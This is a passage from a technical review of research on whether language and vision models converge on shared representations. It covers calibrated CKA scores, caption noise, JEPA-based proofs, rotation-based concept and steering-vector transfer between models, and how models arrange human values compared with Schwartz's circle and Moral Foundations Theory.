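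Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reply in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions matter. They compared 21 language models, the newest from 2025, with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Across models, the correlation between agreement with DINOv3 and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with long, detailed photograph captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the long captions to a tenth of their length, so clear visual content seems to matter more than length. Agreement also correlated strongly with scores on science questions (0.73) but not with scores on maths problems, which depend less on knowing what things are like.

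This restores the trend for models as a group but doesn't quite answer Koepke. The 21 models include some of the early families that Huh tested, and a correlation across old and new models can be high even if the newest have stopped improving. Herbst's group also used only ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so its results concern coarse agreement. Text-image scores exceeded 0.3 with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

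Even good captions are noisy evidence of what a picture shows, because people describing the same photograph mention different details. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, Kutlu (2026) uses several captions per scene to estimate how much this noise lowers CKA scores. The measured score is the underlying agreement multiplied by a reliability factor for the images and another for the text. For example, an underlying agreement of 0.6 would give a measured score of 0.42 if the images were perfectly reliable and a single caption had a reliability of 0.7. Using only two captions per video clip, Kutlu predicted the scores obtained by averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions, with an average error of at most 0.004.

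The correction can change which model ranks highest. With single captions, a 22-million-parameter sentence encoder agreed with DINOv2 better than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After the correction, it fell behind the Pythia models on the video clips. Within the Pythia family, uncorrected agreement fell as model size increased, largely because the larger models were more sensitive to a caption's wording. A trend with model size can therefore reflect sensitivity to wording as well as differences in how the models arrange the world.

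Many-to-many pairing also lowers the scores. Koepke and colleagues used collections with 11 generated captions for each photograph or 12 generated pictures for each caption, and scores fell as they added captions or pictures, even when any caption of the right photograph counted as a match. When one caption has 12 pictures, the nearest neighbours of each picture will often be the other 11, while the caption's neighbours have to describe something else. Koepke and colleagues treat the fall as a fault in the measure, not as evidence that the models disagree. The fall still matters for the hypothesis because the original evidence came from data with one caption per picture, as the theory assumes.

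### How size can inflate a score

Larger models can also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two, width and depth. Width is the length of a model's vectors. With 1,024 items, even two sets of random vectors thousands of numbers long have a CKA well above zero, and it rises as the vectors get longer. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs and so more chances of a high score by luck.

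Gröger's group corrects for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. They repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find the threshold *τ* that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.20.

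Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of models on Huh's data. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which has a low chance level at any width, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

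A correlation of 0.45 is weaker but not zero, and the result depends on the choice of layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that calibrated CKA still trends in the same direction with model size when measured at a fixed middle or final layer. The paper therefore leaves open whether overall geometry converges.

Gröger's group finds that local agreement survives, while Koepke's finds that it collapses. These conclusions seem to contradict each other, but Gröger's neighbourhoods were also ten items out of 1,024, which Koepke's group regards as coarse. Gröger's group mainly tests whether agreement rises with ability, whereas Koepke's ImageNet results measure how much agreement there is. CKA can be fairly high for most models without rising much as they improve.

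*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that apparent convergence may reflect accidental correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. Calibration by shuffling makes pure accident an unlikely explanation for the shared neighbours, but it can't rule out that both models rely on the same quirk of the data, such as the way Wikipedia illustrates and captions articles about politicians, because shuffling removes the links created by such quirks along with all the others.

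### A theorem for learners that receive paired views

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) sets out conditions under which separately trained models must agree. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar vectors to two inputs its developers have paired, while a second part of the training objective keeps the vectors spread out. A pair can be two observations of one scene, such as two people's captions of a photograph, or two altered copies of one observation, such as the same caption with different words hidden.

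The proof is short. Suppose each state of the world has its own picture and its own sentence, and that the training pairs link the same states, equally often, for both. The image model's task can then be rewritten as a task about states, and so can the text model's. They turn out to be the same task, so they have the same solutions. If the best solution is unique except for rotation, then for every state *z*

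$$f_{\text{image}}(\text{picture of }z)=Q\,f_{\text{text}}(\text{sentence about }z)$$

where *Q* is one fixed rotation (or reflection). Since *Q* leaves every distance unchanged, the two models have exactly the same concept geometry.

Like Huh, Balestriero and LeCun assume that the world is finite and that training reaches the best possible solution. They prove uniqueness for one kind of JEPA and assume it for the kind in their experiments. They extend the result to scenes with many captions, but each caption must still identify its scene completely, which real captions don't do.

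The theory also suggests why language models' representations only partly match those of image models. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction resembles a JEPA whose pairs are the beginning of a text and its continuation. The same author wrote both, so the model can predict one from the other partly by writing style, which pictures don't share. By contrast, two people's descriptions of the same photograph have little in common except the scene.

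To test this, they trained small text models on the text attached to 940 million web images, then compared those models with the image model DINOv2 on Huh's 1,024 image-text pairs.

| Text model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts about one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| JEPA, altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
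| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |

The top score of 0.184 is the average of three training runs. A fourth run with a different setting scored 0.121, which lowers the average to 0.168. The small model also beat the two large ones on 5,000 pairs from another collection, where comparing ten neighbours is a somewhat finer test. But 5,000 is far fewer than the millions of items at which Koepke's scores fell sharply.

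The comparison with Qwen and Llama is weaker evidence about training on text alone than it appears, because the small model learned from descriptions written by a model that had received the pictures, though it never received any itself. Two of the three texts for each image came from this captioning model, which receives pictures through CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures with their captions. In a smaller test, replacing those descriptions with a text-only paraphrase of the original web text reduced the score from 0.107 to 0.060.

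The comparison between training methods doesn't have this problem, because all three small models were trained on the same texts. The effect also appears with captions that people wrote. On Flickr photographs with five human captions each, the score was 0.232 for a JEPA trained on pairs of different captions for the same photograph, 0.132 for one trained on altered copies and 0.122 for next-token prediction. The choice of training pairs can evidently matter more than model size. But pairing the captions requires knowing which ones belong to the same photograph, so the text carries some information about the pictures even when the model never receives them.

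Existing models may already be close to what the theorem describes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the representations of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation, which would also make it easier to transfer a concept from one model to another.

### Asking a language model to imagine seeing

A text-only model's agreement with an image model also depends on what it is prompted to do. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models the captions from Huh's test and asked them to imagine seeing what each one described. The models then wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged the internal vectors over those tokens. Continuing a caption without that instruction already raised agreement with the image model DINOv2. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the instruction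 to see raised it further and lowered agreement with an audio model, while an instruction to hear did the opposite.

Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without the instruction, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the neighbours were other foods.

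The change comes from what the model writes. When the researchers took the vectors before the model had written anything, the instruction lowered agreement. Rewriting the continuations without sensory words also lowered agreement. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered it too, so the details have to suit the scene. In effect, the model supplies the detailed caption that Wikipedia lacks, using what it has learned from text about how such things usually look.

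This means tests on short captions underestimate how much a text-only model has learned about appearances, but it doesn't show that the model has a second, more visual arrangement of concepts. A simple check would be to give the finished descriptions to another language model without any instruction. If that model matched DINOv2 just as well, the improvement would come from the wording of the descriptions. The instruction had a small practical benefit, raising a score from 64.78 to 67.14 on yes-or-no questions about pictures that the model was given only as captions.

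### People chose the pictures and the words

Under Huh's theory, text and image models agree because sentences and pictures record the same world. But people also choose what to record in both. A photographer points the camera at the dog rather than the gravel behind it, and the caption writer mentions the dog for much the same reasons. Wikipedia's editors choose pictures that illustrate an article's subject. Two models could therefore agree because dogs form a natural group, because people treat them as one when taking and describing photographs, or for both reasons.

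These explanations are hard to separate, as Kutlu's method shows. Averaging many captions removes each writer's quirks but keeps the habits writers share, such as naming people before furniture, and counts them as part of the scene. As Kutlu points out, the corrected score therefore measures agreement with the caption people would typically write. Developers' choices can also affect agreement. Balestriero and LeCun found that DINOv2, which learned from crops of single photographs, agreed better with an image model trained on crops than with one trained on different frames of the same video (0.144 against 0.132). Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

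Ramidi and Scharp accept that similarity structures align across pictures and text but see no reason to call the result Platonic. They argue that reality is not a representation, so it is unclear what the models are supposed to converge on. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis by treating brain activity as another record of the same reality. But human attention also determined what the pictures and captions contain, so agreement with human brains can't show whether the alignment comes from a shared reality or from what people attend to.

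People choose what to photograph and describe, and a model that learns their priorities from photographs and captions may arrange everyday things as they do for that reason. This selection is not a defect when the question is whether models learn human-like concepts. It does matter for the stronger claim that any capable learner would find the same concepts, which is also part of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

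Training image models on pictures that nobody chose would give better evidence. Researchers could train one model on frames from cameras that record at fixed intervals in random places, and another on the same number of ordinary photographs taken in those places. They would then measure how closely each model matches a language model on a third set of pictures with detailed descriptions. If the two image models recognised objects equally well but only the one trained on ordinary photographs matched the language model, people's choices of what to photograph would probably explain the match. If both matched it equally well, those choices could not be the explanation, although the text would still reflect what people find worth writing about.

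## Can a concept be carried from one model into another?

Two models can agree on which concepts are neighbours but store them in unrelated coordinates, so the vector for "elephant" in one model can't be used directly in the other. Researchers can test whether a concept transfers by fitting a map between the models on some concepts and then applying it to a concept left out of the fit. If a text-only model's "elephant" vector, once mapped, makes the second model output "elephant", the concept has transferred. CKA and nearest-neighbour scores can't show this because they only compare vectors, without testing what a vector does inside a model.

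### Stretching and turning

A linear map multiplies each vector by a matrix. It can turn a whole space, stretch it in some directions and squash it in others. A rotation can only turn the space (most researchers also allow a mirror image), so it preserves every length and angle. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the best rotation. If concept *i* has the vector *aᵢ* in the first model and *bᵢ* in the second, the best rotation is

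$$R=\underset{R^\top R=I}{\arg\min}\ \sum_i\lVert R\,a_i-b_i\rVert^2=UV^\top,\qquad\text{where}\quad U\Sigma V^\top=\sum_i b_i a_i^\top$$

The expression on the right splits a matrix into a rotation *V*ᵀ, a stretch Σ and another rotation *U*. Procrustes analysis keeps only the rotations.

Suppose one model places "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0.8, 0.6), and another places them at (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn anticlockwise maps the first model's positions exactly onto the second's. If the first model has "car" at (0, −1), the same rotation predicts (1, 0) for "car" in the second, which a researcher can check. An unrestricted linear map is a weaker test, because in two dimensions it could fit almost any positions for "dog" and "cat".

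A linear map can succeed between models with different concept geometries because it can stretch one to fit the other. A perfect rotation exists only if the distances between concepts already match, so finding one adds no evidence of a shared geometry beyond comparing those distances. Researchers can get new evidence by mapping concepts that weren't used to fit the map and testing what the receiving model does with them.

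### From pictures to words

The method comes from research on translation. Balestriero and LeCun recount that researchers found a linear map between word vectors trained separately on different languages. The map could be as simple as a rotation, and researchers could find it without any pairs of translated words.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained one linear layer to turn an image encoder's output into input for GPT-J, a text-only model, and left both models unchanged. GPT-J then captioned photographs of 50 kinds of animal. It named the right animal 59 per cent of the time when the encoder was CLIP, which had learned from captions, and 43 per cent with an encoder that had learned from class labels. With BEIT, which had learned only to fill in hidden parts of pictures, it was right 13 per cent of the time. But when GPT-J named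 the wrong animal, that animal resembled the right one about as closely with BEIT as with the other encoders.

BEIT seems to have conveyed what an animal looked like but rarely what kind of animal it was. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT further trained on class labels, the captions improved greatly and were better than CLIP's on one of two collections. The linear layer had millions of weights trained on captions, so the study shows that GPT-J could use the information in the images, but not that the two models had the same geometry.

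Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) used the stricter rotation in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* For each concept, they averaged an image model's vectors over many pictures and a language model's vectors over Wikipedia sentences containing the concept's name. They fitted the rotation on 70 per cent of the concepts and tested it on the rest. With the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates for 64 per cent of concepts, but it was the nearest for only about 5 per cent. The baselines placed the right word among the 100 nearest for under 1 per cent of concepts.

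That image model was trained with labels. One trained without them reached about 55 per cent, which is better evidence that pictures alone can lead to a similar arrangement. But the test still relied on human categories, because Li and colleagues averaged pictures that people had already sorted into classes. Ambiguous words also aligned poorly. In the best pairing, the success rate was 57 per cent for names with one meaning and 25 per cent for names with four or more.

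### Translation without matching pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the pairs. They took vectors for a million passages from one text encoder and for a million different passages from another. Their method, vec2vec, trains neural networks to translate between the two spaces under several constraints:

- Translated vectors should be hard to tell apart from the second encoder's real ones.
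- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Similarities between passages should survive the translation.

To test the result, the researchers translated a new passage's vector and looked for its nearest match among 8,192 vectors from the second encoder. The nearest match was the same passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. Three of the five encoders were built on the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so the important results are those between unrelated encoders. These cover nearly the whole range from 82 to 100 per cent. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which had paired GPT-4's colours with people's, failed on these pairs even though it received the same passages from both encoders.

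The translation was less reliable on text that was less like its training data, which consisted of Wikipedia passages and questions about them. On medical records, it found the right match between unrelated encoders only 1 to 60 per cent of the time. It was also much weaker with CLIP, finding the right match 0 to 35 per cent of the time when translating into CLIP's space and 0 to 72 per cent when translating out of it, although CLIP was processing text here, not pictures. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

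Simpler methods now look for a rotation instead. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies one of them, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), to brain responses from two people at a time. The method sorts each person's responses into clusters, then matches clusters across the two people using the similarities among each person's own clusters. It fits a rotation to these provisional pairs, then repeatedly finds new pairs and refits.

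Finding a map without matched pairs is harder between pictures and text. Li and colleagues tried several existing algorithms, and all failed. When the researchers started the search near the rotation they had fitted with pairs, the algorithms sometimes recovered it. This suggests that the two spaces are similar enough to match, but that these algorithms could not find the match without a starting point close to it.

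### The Jacobian lens

Most of these studies compare the states that inputs produce in a model. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow compare how changes to those states affect the output. They use the Jacobian lens, which finds the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

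A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its final state with that word's output vector *u*. To trace this score back to an earlier layer, researchers measure how a small change to each number in that layer would alter each number in the final state. They average these effects over many passages to get a matrix *J*. The lens vector for the word is then

$$v=J^\top u$$

An ordinary representation of "dog" is a model's internal state after it processes the word, whereas the lens vector for "dog" is the change to its internal state that would make the model produce the word.

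Murphy and Brostow computed lens vectors for 1,456 English words in 23 language models from five families. They compared models from different families using the corrected form of CKA, which averages zero for unrelated models. Agreement rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers. The output vectors alone gave 0.64, which means much of the agreement was there before the researchers traced anything back through the layers. Agreement was still 0.72 after they removed the similarities predicted by word co-occurrence and GloVe, so simple word statistics don't fully explain it. Agreement increased with model size, but mostly below about a billion parameters.

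They then tested whether a rotation could carry a steering vector between models. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors for 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared the transferred vectors' side effects with those of the receiving model's own vectors. In the middle layers, the correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the best linear map, and in the late layers it was 0.72 and 0.78. The ratio of these correlations gives the headline result that a rotation keeps 92 per cent of the best linear map's steering effect. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in how far each model's space extends in different directions.

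A transferred vector behaves much like the receiving model's own vector for the same word, but the two models may still use the word differently. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vector for the same word, the side effects in models from different families correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. The rotation maps "dog" to roughly the right place in the second model, and that model's own associations then determine the effects of steering with it.

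### Changing what a model sees

Murphy and Brostow also sent lens vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and SDXL, an image generator. For Qwen3-VL, they subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to the model's internal representation of a dog photograph. The model then answered that the picture showed an elephant. For SDXL, they changed the representation of the written prompt. The table shows how often the receiver produced the intended word or object. The language models were tested in their middle layers.

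| Receiver | Concepts tested | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector | Rotated GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 300 words | 96% | 92% | 98% | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 12 objects | 87% | 84% | 99% | 51% |
| SDXL | 40 objects | 55% | 66% | 89% | 43% |

One of the four language models behind the Qwen3-VL figure had been trained on images, but the three text-only models did slightly better, at 91 per cent.

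Steering Qwen3-VL changed more than the word it used for an object. When a picture showed two dogs side by side and the researchers steered only one half, the model named the new object in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests. They also asked about properties such as having wheels or being able to fly. Where the old and new objects differed, the answers matched those for a real picture of the new object 74 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without steering. But the same vector also made the model name the new object in 38 per cent of tests on unrelated photographs and 26 per cent on plain grey images. Some of the effect is therefore a general push towards the new object's name, whatever the picture shows.

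GloVe also succeeded 51 per cent of the time, so vectors learned only from which words occur together can do much of this. Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures paired with text. Its ordinary representations of image patches shared no detectable geometry with the language models. Only its lens vectors shared geometry with them, and researchers compute those by tracing the model's answers back to the picture. The agreement is therefore in how parts of a picture lead to words.

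The difference between two concepts may also be easier to transfer than a single concept. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared 44 image and text encoders and found that the directions from one item to another can agree across encoders even when the items' positions do not.

### Classifiers that never received text

To rule out training on text, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. In the lens, each class's output weights replace a word's output vector. They fitted a rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 other classes, excluding close relatives of the test classes from the fit.

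The transfer worked in both directions for all 437 combinations of a classifier and a language model. A vector from a language model multiplied the odds of the intended class, relative to the other classes, by about 20, while the classifier's own vector multiplied them by more than 700,000. On the logarithmic scale the researchers use, the transferred vector had 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own. Vectors transferred from classifiers to language models had 20 per cent of the effect of the language models' own. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so the transfer carried the general category better than the exact class.

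These classifiers learned no words, but ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so training rewarded them for separating things that English has different nouns for. The result was different for DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders, which had learned without labels. When Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to each, the lens vectors agreed with language models less than they did when the encoders' layers were random. The encoders' ordinary representations still agreed with language models, so the problem is in how the encoders' states lead to class names, and the simple classifier may be part of the cause. A video encoder that had also learned without labels did match other video models when the researchers used it with a more elaborate classifier.

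The class names also supply the pairing. The researchers knew which class number meant "goldfish" and used hundreds of such matches to fit the rotation. The experiment shows that the two arrangements are similar enough for known pairs to predict new ones, but not that either model could find the match alone.

The choice of words also limits the conclusion. Of the 1,456 words in the comparison of language models, 939 were nouns, 322 verbs, 145 adjectives and 50 adverbs, and every test with photographs used visible objects or animals. Li and colleagues did fit a rotation on nouns alone and test it on other kinds of words, though these also had to have pictures. In their best pairing, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 1,690 for 57 per cent of adjectives and 61 per cent of verbs, compared with less than 8 per cent for guessing, but it was almost never the nearest.

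There is some evidence that a rotation can carry more abstract concepts between language models. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation to ordinary representations of words and used it to transfer directions for seven behavioural traits between four chat models. The transferred directions had 57 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions (uncertainty range 38 to 78 per cent).

### Similar representations, different reasoning

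Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 language models, with two larger ones as a check. They split each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

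The drop may exaggerate the difference in reasoning. The last layers prepare the next token, so two models that reason alike but start their answers differently could score low. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Murphy and Brostow also found substantial agreement in late layers, though they compared single words rather than whole problems.

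Usama and Chang also found that untrained networks agreed more than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 versus 0.612), which they attribute to the networks' shared design. Problems that share many words may also get similar vectors in any network, trained or not, and ordinary CKA tends to be too high when vectors are long. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison, which used the corrected score, replacing the trained layers with random ones lowered agreement from 0.78 to 0.57. Training can therefore increase agreement about words, even if much of the raw agreement about whole problems occurs without it.

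Usama and Chang also looked for information about correctness that models share. A probe trained on one model was right 66 per cent of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly, and removing the directions it used changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. They infer that models share this information without using it. But always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9 per cent of the time, so the probe had found little information to remove.

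Their comparison of easy and hard problems is more informative. Models agreed more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Maths was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because arithmetic allows few correct methods. In the other subjects, greater agreement between models did not indicate better understanding of the problem.

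## Do models arrange values the way people do?

Nobody can photograph or physically measure a value such as fairness, so models have to learn about values mainly from what people write. Researchers have no equivalent of CIELAB for values, so most compare models with one of two theories from psychology, Schwartz's circle of values or Moral Foundations Theory.

### Two maps of human values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people in all cultures share a set of basic values, and that these values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, have compatible goals, so one person can easily pursue both, while values on opposite sides, such as independence and obedience, conflict. The current version of the theory has 19 values in four regions: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature).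 Schwartz's first tests covered 20 countries, and *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), a study of how to detect values in text, cites broad support for the circle across cultures. However, questionnaire data reproduce the circle only approximately.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, holds that moral judgment draws on separate concerns, or foundations. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberty was added later. The theory sorts them into foundations that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and foundations that bind people into groups (loyalty, authority and sanctity).

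The two groups of foundations have weaker support across cultures than the circle does. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Mohammad Atari's team, which found in 2023 that relations among the foundations vary considerably between societies and that no single grouping fits every society. The team also split fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned.

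Psychologists drew both maps mainly from questionnaires about what people care about. Power sits next to achievement because people who value one tend to value the other. Unlike participants in the colour and tool studies, respondents did not have to judge how similar the concepts are. Someone may see loyalty and authority as quite different ideas even if the same people tend to care about both. A model could therefore share people's sense of which values are alike and still match neither map.

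### The circle in numbers

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested language models against a version of the circle with 20 values, which adds objectivity to Schwartz's 19. They spaced the values evenly, 18 degrees apart. For two values *k* steps apart, counting the shorter way round, the predicted similarity is

$$T=\cos(18^\circ\times k)$$

| Steps | Angle | Predicted similarity | Example |
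|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18° | 0.95 | Caring for one's own group, and justice for all people |
| 2 | 36° | 0.81 | Achievement, and control of resources |
| 3 | 54° | 0.59 | Justice for all people, and objectivity |
| 5 | 90° | 0 | Independent thought, and dominance over others |
| 8 | 144° | −0.81 | Excitement, and tradition |
| 10 | 180° | −1 | Freedom to act, and obeying rules |

The theory supplies the order of the values, but their even spacing is an assumption. Justice for all people and objectivity both belong to the family Schwartz calls universalism, yet they are predicted to be less similar than achievement and wealth. This is only because the list divides universalism into four values, which take up four places on the circle. So even a model that arranged values exactly as people do might not score 1.

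### Steering vectors for 20 values

Abootorabi's group built 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and a neutral answer. Most came from arguments that human annotators had labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers. The researchers computed a steering vector for each value from 200 examples. The simplest method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages the differences between the model's internal states for the two answers. Both answers address the same question, so the subtraction removes much of the topic. The researchers then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each, which removes what they have in common, and compared the cosine similarities of the 190 pairs of vectors with the circle.

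They did this with seven steering methods. Four, including CAA, derive their vectors from the model's activations. The other three search for a vector that makes the model favour the value-based answer. The table shows Spearman correlations with the circle and how much steering increased the share of value-based answers.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Gain, Qwen base (points) | Gain, Llama (points) |
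|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS (activations) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA (activations) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer (activations) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer (activations) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO (answers) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT (answers) | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer (answers) | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
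| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |

The best correlation, 0.51, is moderate. The raw activations, the average internal states for value-based answers with nothing subtracted, agree with the circle much less. This may be because opposing values often share a topic, as when one argument is for obeying a rule and another is for breaking it.

The paper reports a probability below 10⁻¹³ that the best result is due to chance, which overstates the certainty. The calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, but they come from only 20 vectors, and changing one vector alters 19 pairs. Shuffling the names of the values would be a fairer test, and a correlation of 0.5 would very probably still be significant.

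More seriously, some of the geometry may come from the annotators. The 25,517 labelled examples come from only 9,324 arguments, because annotators often linked one argument to several values. Two values can therefore share arguments, which would make their vectors more similar regardless of what the model had learned. When Abootorabi's group favoured arguments with a single label, the SAS score on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and the CAA score on Llama fell from 0.50 to 0.43. The group notes that the score for raw activations also fell, and attributes this to the change of sample. But shared arguments would have raised the raw score too. Only about half the examples in this check had a single label, so some of the effect of shared arguments may remain.

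Within each family, larger models matched the circle better. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Across families, general ability predicted the match poorly, as it did for everyday objects. Gemma 4 31B, one of the strongest open models, scored 0.38, lower than a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters did. Small differences between models mean little, since the paper reports both 0.37 and 0.50 for CAA on Llama 3.1 8B in different comparisons.

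Instruction tuning lowered the match for all seven methods, although it had made models' groupings of everyday objects more human-like. The evidence on values comes from one Qwen model, and Qwen may be unusual. Yu and colleagues measured how clearly models separate moral text from text about social norms. Tuning reduced that separation for all five moral foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral.

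### How a vector can steer without the geometry

On Qwen, vectors optimised on answers steered nearly as well as the others, although their arrangement was almost unrelated to the circle. This happens because many different vectors can have the same effect on an answer. Suppose a model gives the value-based answer when the first number in its internal state is high enough. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) both raise that number by 1, so they steer equally well, but their cosine similarity is −0.6. A real model's internal state has thousands of numbers, so such vectors can differ in many more ways. Optimising only for the answer can produce any of them, including one that is largely unrelated to how the model represents the value.

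Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the model's concept of a value. The model may also have the circular geometry even if a particular vector doesn't fit it, since CAA recovered some of that geometry from the same model. On Llama, three of the four activation-based methods steered much better than the optimised vectors.

They also differ in their side effects. Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards one value at a time and tested it on the other 19, after removing general differences in how easily each value steers or changes. On the circle, steering towards a value should help its neighbours most and its opposite least. The researchers averaged the effects at each of the ten distances and scored how consistently they declined, with 1 meaning a perfectly steady decline. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the optimised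 ones between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the optimised vectors had negative scores, so their effects tended to grow with distance. This test is useful independent evidence because it doesn't compare vectors, though its questions come from the same overlapping labels.

### Does ordinary text contain the circle?

The months form a circle because writers mention nearby months in similar contexts. Values may differ, because people often discuss a value by setting it against its opposite, as in debates about freedom and public order. Such debates would bring opposing values together in text, just as writing about traffic lights and Christmas brings red and green together.

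Yeste and Rosso offer some indirect evidence from a classifier they trained on 44,758 sentences to detect the 19 values. In training, they penalised wrong guesses more the further they lay from the right answer on the circle. The true circle helped no more than one with the values in random order. They then adjusted the trained classifier's outputs to favour neighbouring values and discourage opposites. The outputs fitted the circle better without losing accuracy, but this was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose settings that preserved accuracy and measured the fit against the same circle that guided the adjustments.

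A control is more informative, because the same adjustment brought no such improvement when it used the values' co-occurrence in the training sentences instead of the circle. If writers mentioned values together more often the closer they were on the circle, the co-occurrence counts should have helped too. However, only 2,640 of the training sentences expressed more than one value, so the counts were sparse, and two values can also be linked through the other words around them, as the months are.

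### A shared moral direction

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used linear probes to study six moral foundations in three small open models from the OLMo family. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation to distinguish sentences about it from neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic, then treated each probe's weights as a direction and compared the directions by cosine similarity.

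In the middle layers of the smallest model, the average cosine was 0.26 between moral foundations and 0.013 between six non-moral concepts with probes built the same way. The model's moral concepts therefore share a component that the others lack, but it is less clear that this component is moral. It could instead reflect emotional charge, which moral sentences also tend to have, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two. The non-moral concepts also had little reason to share anything, since they ranged across tense, grammaticality and topic. The foundations all belong to one domain, so six emotions or six kinds of illness would make a fairer comparison.

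The probes showed no sign of the theory's two groups. At the layer for which the paper prints all the values, the average cosine is 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them. In the smallest model, the theory's grouping never ranked higher than fourth. But the test could hardly have produced strong evidence for the theory. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the theory's grouping would fit best by chance one time in ten. The test could easily have missed a small tendency towards the two groups.

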